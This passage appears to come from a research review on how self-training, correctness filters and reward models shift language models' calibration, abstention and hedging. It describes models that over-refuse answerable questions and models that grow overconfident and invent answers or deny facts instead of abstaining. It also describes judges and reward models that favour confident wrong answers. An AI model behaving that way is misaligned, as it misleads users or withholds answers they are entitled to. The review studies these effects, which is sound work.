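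By contrast, Qwen-3-8B was underconfident on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose to 89.5%, but its calibration error rose from 0.215 to 0.364. Overconfidence can contribute at most 0.105 at that accuracy, so most of the error came from underconfidence. The model had learned to assess its solutions on MATH, where about half of them were wrong, and may have carried the same low confidence over to easier problems.

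Errors of this kind are often easy to repair. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number, fitted on separate questions, which makes all its confidence levels more extreme or all of them less extreme. On MATH, it reduced the error of Qwen-3-1.7B trained with EpiCaR from 0.297 to 0.079. It reduced the error of Qwen-3-4B trained with STaR from 0.273 to 0.154, still above the 0.093 measured before training.

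### Five rounds without a filter

EpiCaR has no comparison model trained on unfiltered answers, so it can't separate the effect of the filter from that of self-training in general. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) studies self-training without a filter. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions and was then trained on all its answers, right or wrong. The researchers tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions and ran the whole loop three times.

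The researchers had to calibrate the model before they could measure any change, because its average confidence was initially 96% although it got only 57% of the questions right. A model that overconfident has little room to become more so, and anything that makes it less confident improves its calibration error, whether or not the confidence becomes more informative. They therefore fitted a temperature to the original model, kept that temperature fixed, and measured how far average confidence later drifted from accuracy.

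After five rounds, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy (57.3% to 56.7%) and AUROC (0.711 to 0.704) had barely changed. The damage was among the fifth of answers in which the model was most confident, which are the ones a confidence threshold would let through. The share of these that were correct fell from 87% to 80%.

Sumit and colleagues traced the extra confidence to two details of the training. In theory, a model that trains on exact samples of its own output shouldn't change on average. For a question x, the average training signal over the model's own responses y is

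Σ p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Their loop departed from this ideal by training on each answer twice and by using a common sampling setting that leaves out the least likely words. The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out its word probabilities are, fell by 60% between the first round of answers and the fifth. With one pass over each answer and no words left out, it stayed flat, although the researchers ran that version only once.

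A correctness filter changes the sum. It multiplies each term by the binary reward r, and the result is no longer zero:

Σ p(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) r(x, y)

The right-hand side is the gradient of the model's probability of answering correctly. Training therefore moves probability from wrong answers and abstentions to correct answers. Filtering for correct answers makes abstentions decline as the earlier formulas describe, whereas the average training signal without a filter does not push them down. Sumit and colleagues did not test a correctness filter and report no abstention counts, although their instructions allowed the model to express uncertainty.

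In a single run, training on the more confident half of each round's answers left the model 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half barely changed its calibration. A correctness filter might have a milder version of this effect, since a model tends to be more confident in the answers it gets right.

### Correct answers written with a hint

How a model arrives at its correct answers can matter more than the filter. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often mark doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", in the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On 100 hard mathematics problems, the model used 182.5 of these words per response when it worked alone and 8.8 when it was shown a full solution. The responses were also much shorter with the solution, but the rate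 per thousand tokens still fell from 14 to 4.7.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either unaided or with the solution in view. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 92.2% before training, 90.9% after training on unaided responses and 65.5% after training on guided ones. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the corresponding scores were 54.8%, 51.0% and 20.2%.

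Both datasets contained only correct answers, so a correctness filter would have accepted either. The guided responses resemble STaR's rationalizations. The model learns to imitate reasoning written with a hint, when there was no need for doubt, and then has to solve new problems without one. The experiment covered a single round of training, and words like "wait" are part of working through a problem, so the result doesn't show that the model would also stop saying "I don't know".

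### Loops with other kinds of selection

*Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measures abstention over repeated rounds. Two models that can read diagrams, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Mistral's Pixtral-12B, solved plane-geometry problems over four rounds. The researchers filled each model's next prompt with either the examples it had been most confident about or the examples that were actually correct.

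The two versions showed no statistically significant difference in abstention rate, accuracy or calibration. The models differed far more from each other. Average confidence in wrong answers was 70% for Claude and 94% for Pixtral, and showing the models correct examples never reduced this confidence.

This is evidence against the idea that just showing a model its correct answers suppresses abstention more than showing it the answers it was confident in, right or not. It is weak evidence about the effect of a training filter, because the researchers never changed the models' weights. Comparing two ways of selecting examples also can't detect a decline that occurs with both.

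Models that repeatedly revise their own answers can become overconfident even without a filter for correctness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then criticise and revise their answers over several rounds. Calibration error tended to rise, and high-confidence answers were less accurate by the fifth round than in the first. The experiment again relied mostly on prompting rather than training. A version with fine-tuning, which used another group's dataset of corrected answers, improved calibration in the Llama-2 model but worsened it in the DeepSeek model.

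Huang and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models at different points. In the abstract, they recommend recalibrating after every round, but in the results section, they report the lowest error from a single recalibration at the end. Revision apparently shifts a model's confidence enough to undo an earlier correction. By the same logic, a developer who sets a confidence threshold for abstention would need to reset it after each round of training.

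Repeated self-training can also make a model lose knowledge. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters generate a billion tokens of free text per round and continued their pretraining on it for three rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated text without a prompt, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6. The largest drop was on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 29.0 to 26.0. A model that forgets facts but stays as confident as before becomes overconfident, even if training hasn't directly affected how it expresses doubt.

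The researchers also tried a quality filter for one round on the smaller model. They sorted the text by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, and kept the low, middle or high third. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, and none beat the original model's. Perplexity comes from the model itself, so this filter adds no outside information, whereas a correctness filter does. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure calibration or abstention.

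### The missing count of abstentions

No study appears to have counted "I don't know" responses round by round while a model trained on its own correct answers. A filter that keeps only correct answers necessarily removes abstentions from the training data, but how quickly the model's own abstentions decline, and whether they level off, can so far only be calculated.

The closest published measurements come from reinforcement learning that rewards abstention or penalises wrong answers, and they show the abstention rate changing quickly. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), the rate on unanswerable questions rises during training, along with accuracy on answerable ones. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) penalises wrong answers on logic puzzles, and abstention starts low, briefly reaches 97% on the easy puzzles, then settles at a new level. Neither experiment uses a filter that discards abstentions, but both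 record the rate during training as well as at the end, and the final results alone would not show the brief rise to 97%.

Researchers would need few new tools to produce the same record for filtered self-training. They could take a model that abstains on a fair share of factual questions, let it respond freely without requiring a final answer, and train one copy on its correct responses and another on a random sample of its responses of the same size. After every round, they could count abstentions separately for questions the original model usually got right and those it usually got wrong. These counts would show how much of any decline was due to the filter, and whether the model had learned more answers or had only started guessing.

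## Does training for correct reasoning reduce abstention, and do unanswerable questions restore it?

Without a round-by-round count of abstentions, the best available evidence comes from comparing finished models trained to reason their way to correct answers with the models they were trained from. In most of these comparisons, the trained model abstains less. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training restores much of the abstention, but in nearly all the experiments that show this, the model was also told in the prompt that it could say "I don't know".

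### Two reasoning models and their originals

AbstentionBench provides the broadest comparison, combining 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each of two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the instruction-following model it came from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
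| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 24%, is in percentage points. The drop was 20 points for the Llama pair and 28 for the Qwen pair, so the models lost 30% and 39% of their original correct abstentions, while their accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points.

Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of reasoning training. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate but no better at abstaining. Its recall stayed flat on problems adapted from GSM8K and fell on UMWP, a set of math word problems that includes unanswerable ones.

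OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained more often. Its recall was 0.66, close to the 0.69 of GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning stage. Raising o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect either. On graduate-level science questions, its recall was 0.63 at the lowest setting, 0.78 at the middle setting and 0.60 at the highest.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged which responses were abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but this was measured on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models. The judge is also shown whether the model should abstain, which could bias its verdicts towards that answer. However, the same judge scored both models in each pair, so these flaws probably don't explain gaps of 20 and 28 points.

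A difference in procedure is more worrying. The two reasoning models could think for up to 4,000 tokens before the software closed the reasoning and inserted the words "Final Answer", a cue that the instruction-following models did not get. Like the phrase that Yeom and colleagues inserted in the EpiCaR experiments, this cue invites a definite answer, and it may have caused some of the measured drop.

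### What the distilled model can show about filtered data

DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B is the most relevant of these models to the effect of a correctness filter. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama on the examples from the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, about three quarters of which had passed such a filter. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the Llama model itself, so the drop in abstention must come from imitating the examples rather than from a reward that favored guessing during that model's training.

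Several causes besides the filter are still possible. The teacher had already gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, so it may have rarely abstained, leaving the filter few abstentions to remove. Llama 3.3 had also learned some of its abstention habits from Meta's instruction training, and a large new dataset with few abstentions can overwrite those habits. Isolating the filter's effect would require fine-tuning a second copy of Llama on an unfiltered sample of the same teacher's responses.

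The s1.1 model suggests that a large drop in abstention recall doesn't require a correctness filter. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 worked problems, which they chose for difficulty, diversity and quality rather than by checking the final answers. Recall still fell further than in the Llama pair. Both training sets consist largely of answerable problems, each followed by a long chain of reasoning that arrives at an answer. A correctness filter guarantees data of this kind, but developers can also produce it by choosing only answerable questions.

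### Abstention at each stage of Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 models allow a finer comparison because the Allen Institute for AI released a copy after each stage of training. Training starts from a Llama 3.1 base model, which has only been trained to continue text. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

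| After which stage | 8B: recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: recall | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Preference optimization | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Verifiable rewards | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Preference optimization raised recall by 10 points at both sizes. The verifiable-reward stage lowered it by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. These drops fit the theory, but they are small and come from one training run at each size. Accuracy also hardly changed in that stage, so the stage may have had little effect on the models overall.

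The earlier stages are more informative. Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench contains other questions from the same collection, so some of the gain in recall may come from training on similar examples. On questions with missing context, the 8-billion-parameter model's recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few prompts of that type. If they are right, fine-tuning taught the model to abstain on the types of questions for which it had seen examples of abstention, but made it more willing to answer other types.

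### Newer and larger models

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six pairs of reasoning and instruction-following models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used questions from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, which includes school mathematics problems that lack one necessary quantity. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at correctly answering answerable ones. The instruction-following models were better at abstaining than at answering overall, and individually in four of the six pairs.

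The researchers conclude that the reasoning training caused the difference, but their measure can overstate the loss of abstention. They compared the gap between answering and abstaining, which also widens when a reasoning model gets better at answering without getting worse at abstaining.

*Abstain-R1* reports results for a much larger pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model with 671 billion parameters. R1 abstained on fewer of the unanswerable questions than V3 on all three tests: 52.2% compared with 58.4%, 9.1% compared with 31.2%, and 63.8% compared with 72.1%. R1 was also more accurate on the two tests that included answerable questions, slightly on one and clearly on the other. The two models were trained differently after the shared base, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one step, but it shows the same pattern at about ten times the size of the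 largest pair in AbstentionBench.

All of these tests rely mainly on questions that nobody could answer as posed. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) instead used unknown questions, asking 27 models about additions to the video game Minecraft that were too recent to appear in the training data. Thirteen of the models can run with extended reasoning switched on or off. When the models had no documents to consult, switching it on significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the thirteen, by 14 points on average, and significantly raised it in none.

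The lost abstentions mostly turned into denials. For example, when asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on answered that the game had no such item and that it would therefore provide 0 points. The correct answer is 4. The model's unfamiliarity with the item was not enough to establish that it didn't exist.

This result depends on the scoring rule, since the finding about reasoning changed when Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions. The judge in AbstentionBench does count a response that challenges a question's premise as an abstention, so the two benchmarks could score the same reply in opposite ways. The experiment also uses the same model weights in both conditions, so it measures the effect of reasoning, not of the training that produced it.

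A smaller test found no consistent effect of reasoning length. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a benchmark of psychiatric cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on cases with too little information. It failed to abstain in 24.2% of them with reasoning off, 18.9% with a budget of 128 reasoning tokens, and 23.2% with 2,048. Together, these studies provide stronger evidence that reasoning training lowers abstention than that longer reasoning does.

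### Doubt in the reasoning but not in the answer

A reasoning model may identify a question as unanswerable in its reasoning and answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found this when they gave the judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. Recall rose because the reasoning often expressed uncertainty that the answer left out, but precision fell because the models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer.

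Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this mismatch in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (AAAI 2026). They gave five reasoning models 284 unanswerable competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The abstention rate ranged from 16.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B.

The distilled Llama gave an invented answer to 27.8% of the problems and failed to reach any conclusion within the token limit on another 55.3%. It often kept returning to the same gap in the problem and trying another way around it. This affects how to read AbstentionBench, where the software cut the reasoning short and prompted the model for a final answer, which would turn some unfinished attempts into guesses.

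The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. It could often explain the flaw in the problem too, although this was easier because the researchers told it that the problem was unanswerable when they asked for an explanation.

A different test avoids this kind of leading question. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only the model's internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal states therefore differed between the two kinds of problem, but the probe may have picked up traces of the editing that made the problems unanswerable,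 and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

Acting on that signal increased abstention without retraining. Whenever the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the software inserted an instruction not to make assumptions and to stop with "I don't know" if anything was missing. The distilled Llama's abstention rate rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about 1 point. Stopping the reasoning early without the instruction raised the abstention rate to just 26.1% and increased the share of invented answers.

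Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models also tend to recognize early that information is missing, within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They then trained four models with a reward that discourages reasoning beyond that point, on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

None of this work on internal signals compares a model before and after reasoning training, so it can't show what the training changed. It does suggest that models can often still recognise a question as unanswerable after they have stopped saying so.

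### Reinforcement learning on answerable problems

Song, Shi and Zhao, in their study of the "hallucination tax", measured the same models before and after a known course of training, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between the pairs above. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO.

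In the ordinary training, every problem had an answer, and abstention on unanswerable questions fell in all four models. On 600 questions from UMWP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The researchers also tested the models on unanswerable competition problems and on SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Across the four models and three question sets, eleven of the twelve abstention rates after training were below 10%.

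All four models had low average abstention rates across the three tests before this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, already tried to answer 70% of the unanswerable UMWP problems. A fall from 30% to 8% is large in relative terms, but it doesn't show how far the rate would fall in a model that abstained reliably.

The scoring also accepted only "I don't know" in a box as an abstention. Each question came with an instruction to reply that way if the model didn't know the answer. A model that explained what was missing but put anything else in the box got no credit.

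This result agrees with the run described earlier, in which a binary reward eliminated abstention on factual questions. The two experiments used different algorithms and subjects, so it is less likely that either result comes from a quirk of its setup.

### Replacing one problem in ten

The remedy mentioned earlier rewards abstention on problems made unanswerable. To create these problems, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini edit DeepScaleR problems, for instance by deleting a key fact or making it vague, or by adding an impossible condition. They called the collection Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

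One of the original problems describes a set of consecutive whole numbers, starting with 1, on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The set must have run from 1 to 69, and the missing number is 7. The edited version leaves out "starting with 1". Now the numbers could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 missing, so the question no longer has a single answer. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained on some SUM problems worked out that several sets would fit and replied "I don't know".

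The table compares the models after ordinary training and after training on a mixture in which 10% of the problems were edited.

| Model | UMWP abstention, ordinary → mixed | SelfAware abstention, ordinary → mixed | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
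| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 |

Adding unanswerable problems to the training data raised abstention above its original level in the three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable UMWP problems, compared with 30% before any of this training. The smallest model's abstention rate barely changed on mathematics. It needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems, which raised its average abstention rate across the three tests to about 90%.

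Replacing some training problems with unanswerable ones lowered each model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 2 to 4 points. The largest drops were on a set of 40 competition problems, where the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy fell more, from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for the Llama model. Replacing only 1% had little effect on abstention, so the useful range in these experiments was between 1% and 30%, depending on the model.

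The SelfAware figures are weak evidence that abstention learned from mathematics carries over to factual questions. The researchers tested only the unanswerable part of SelfAware, and all their answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 1.00. An abstention rate of 0.99 could therefore mean excellent judgement or severe over-refusal.

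Nor does this part of SelfAware show what the models do with unknown questions, because nobody knows the answers to the questions in it.

Another limitation is the quality of the edited problems. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples and judged that o3-mini had edited about 87% correctly. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.519, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which shows that even experts find it hard to decide whether an olympiad problem has become unanswerable. If 13% of the edits failed, a mixture with 10% edited problems would contain about 1.3% faulty ones, and training would reward the model for not answering any of those that still had an answer.

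### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* rewards a model both for abstaining on an unanswerable question and for explaining the problem, because "I don't know" doesn't help much if someone has accidentally left out a number. Abstaining earns 0.3, and correctly naming what is missing or wrong earns a further 0.7. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

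The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then used GRPO on a mixture of problems, roughly 30% of them unanswerable. On their main test, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share on which it also gave a correct explanation rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. Most of the test came from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples, so these results are weaker evidence of improvement on questions from other sources.

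The effect transferred unevenly across the three subsets of a multiple-choice test. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 35.8% to 60.6% in the subset about well-known and obscure entities, but only from 39.7% to 45.5% in the one about South Indian classical music. In the subset drawn from the MMLU exam, it fell slightly, from 15.0% to 14.6%.

Comparing the final model with a version trained without unanswerable questions gives a better idea of the downside of including them than comparing it with the original model.

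| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The model trained only on answerable questions was more accurate but almost never abstained. The full method, which also trains on unanswerable questions, raised abstention on answerable questions by about 20 points. Right and wrong answers each fell by roughly 10 points, so about half of the extra abstentions were over-refusals and the rest prevented mistakes. Abstaining at random would have prevented a mistake only about 32% of the time, since that is the share of the other model's responses to answerable questions that were wrong. Training on unanswerable questions therefore seems to have taught the model a little about which answerable questions it would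 get wrong.

Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained on 36.2% of them and its accuracy fell to 46.1%. The penalty therefore accounts for much of the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain.

The ability to explain what is missing came mostly from the fine-tuning examples. A version trained with reinforcement learning alone abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but explained the problem correctly on only 8.5%. With both stages, the rate of correct explanations was 55.1%, and removing the reward for explanations lowered it only to 50.2%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces sometimes, and the original model almost never gave a correct explanation.

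### Removing the permission to say "I don't know"

*Abstain-R1* also tested how much abstention prompting could produce without further training. The original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was given five worked examples in its prompt, one of which showed an abstention. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, compared with 68.1% after training. Its abstention rate on answerable questions also rose, from 18.8% to 23.2%.

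A written instruction can have a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before a conversation, listing situations in which they should not answer. This raised recall in both reasoning and instruction-following models without much loss of precision. In their main tests, the models were not told that they could abstain. Models in the "hallucination tax" experiments and the study by Liu and colleagues were told this throughout.

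Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of removing the instruction inviting abstention. Their training data included SUM problems, and their reward gave small credit for abstaining. With the instruction in place, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on the SUM test rose from 5.5% to between 74% and 78%, depending on how the researchers supervised its reasoning.

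A separate experiment included the instruction in only half of the training prompts. When the model was then tested without the instruction, its accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had seen thousands of prompts without the instruction during training, so unfamiliarity with such prompts can't be the reason.

One plausible explanation is that GRPO provides no training signal when all responses in a group earn the same reward, as happens on an unanswerable question when the model never abstains. The instruction makes the model abstain often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. Training would then strengthen abstention only on prompts with the instruction, and the other half of the data would contribute almost nothing.

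The paper reports this result in a single paragraph, without naming the model or giving a table, so the exact figure needs replication before anyone relies on it. The scoring may also have been too strict, because a model without the instruction might point out that a number is missing but not use the expected phrase, and an automatic check could count that as a failure.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt of the finished product. This is easy to do, but it protects only users whose version of the model includes that prompt. The instruction also matters in later rounds of self-training. If developers generate the next dataset without it, the model may produce hardly any abstentions, leaving few to train on even if the filter is designed to keep them.

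## What happens to answers that are hedged rather than withheld?

Unlike an abstention, a hedged answer passes a correctness filter if it is right. But developers also select and reward responses using graders whose scores can depend on wording. These include reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Either may give a correct answer a lower score because of its tone.

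A correctness filter removes a larger share of hedged answers only because they are wrong more often. A grader that penalizes hedging favors the unhedged version of an answer on both easy and hard questions. Training on its scores therefore rewards dropping the hedge, however likely the model is to be right.

### Human preferences and early reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the origin of this dislike in the preference data used to train an early open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. In each pair of texts, annotators had chosen one and rejected the other. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). The annotators therefore did not favor emphatic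 confidence, but they did tend to reject hedged text.

The difference is small, and the paired texts also differed in content, so some of the hedged ones may have been worse for that reason. The reward model's scores differed far more. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities, where each reply was only an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Leaving out the answer isolates the effect of the wording, but a reward model would not normally score replies like these.

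Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a test of reward models, without changing anything else in the responses. The number was a random whole number, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. When two copies of the same response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better response had the low number and the worse response had the high one, the models preferred the worse response much more often than they had without the numbers.

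Leng and colleagues argue that this bias makes models overconfident when developers train them against such rewards. Their calibration results only partly support this. For Llama3-8B, calibration error was lower after reinforcement learning in nine of twelve comparisons, but calibration error can fall without the model becoming less confident. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257 because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was accuracy plus calibration error, which gives about 98% before training and nearly 100% after.

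One of their remedies scores the response without its confidence statement and then adjusts the reward:

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the bare response, r̄ a running average of such scores, and s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A response that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A response that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%, so admitting doubt about a poor answer pays. On CommonsenseQA, with Llama3-8B answering directly, this lowered the calibration error from 0.173 with ordinary rewards to 0.046. The method needs no reference answers, but it relies on the reward model's opinion of quality. A fluent wrong answer with an above-average score would still earn more by claiming certainty.

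### Judges with the correct answer in front of them

An LLM judge that compares responses with a reference should be less affected by tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with the EMBER benchmark. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing. People had already labeled each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers had GPT-4o add common expressions of certainty or uncertainty, and human annotators checked the results. Each judge was given the question, the reference answer and one version of the response. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

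| Judge | Plain version accepted | Hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

As the filter, GPT-4o would have rejected about one in four correct hedged answers, compared with one in fourteen plain ones. GPT-4-turbo showed no such bias on these answers. On correct answers from New Bing, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell less with hedging, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

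Hedging also made most judges reject more wrong answers. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's plain wrong answers and 88.6% of the hedged ones. This increase fits a general reluctance to accept hedged answers, right or wrong, so it may not reflect better judgment.

Some of the added phrases may have been stronger than ordinary hedges. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names someone, which a strict judge could reasonably treat as declining to answer. But human judges did not read the hedges that way. On 100 of the questions, their verdicts were 87.3% accurate for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

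The human result is compatible with the bias in the preference data, because people can dislike a hedge and still recognize that the answer is right. In EMBER, people judged whether an answer matched a reference, whereas preference annotators choose the response they like better.

EMBER's results show that wording can affect a judge model's verdict even when the judge has a reference answer, so a training filter meant to check correctness may also grade tone. The DeepSeek-R1 recipe used DeepSeek-V3 to compare responses with references when a fixed rule could not, though EMBER did not test that model.

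### Reward models and judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models still penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four question sets covering mathematics, facts and general reasoning.

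A reward model can reasonably score a plain right answer above a hedged right one, because the plain answer is more useful. The hedged right answer should still beat any wrong answer, and a wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one. But all five reward models tested significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was the hedged one.

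Current general-purpose models also show this bias when they act as judges. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers, once in a confident style and once in a hedged style, instructing it to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Same rating |
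|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only when they were worded confidently and 2.8% only when they were hedged.

Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to showing no preference. Its preference was weak in the full test and not significant in a follow-up with 126 papers. But its ratings of an unchanged paper also varied the most between runs, which makes a small bias hard to detect. When the researchers inserted hedges into the confident versions of all 504 papers, ratings from Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all fell significantly.

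The effect came more from reviewers penalizing hedging than from their rewarding confidence. All six reviewers rated the hedged versions below the original papers, but only two rated the confident versions significantly above them. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in human preferences. EMBER also found a similar pattern, with most judges favoring plain answers most, emphatic ones slightly less and hedged ones least.

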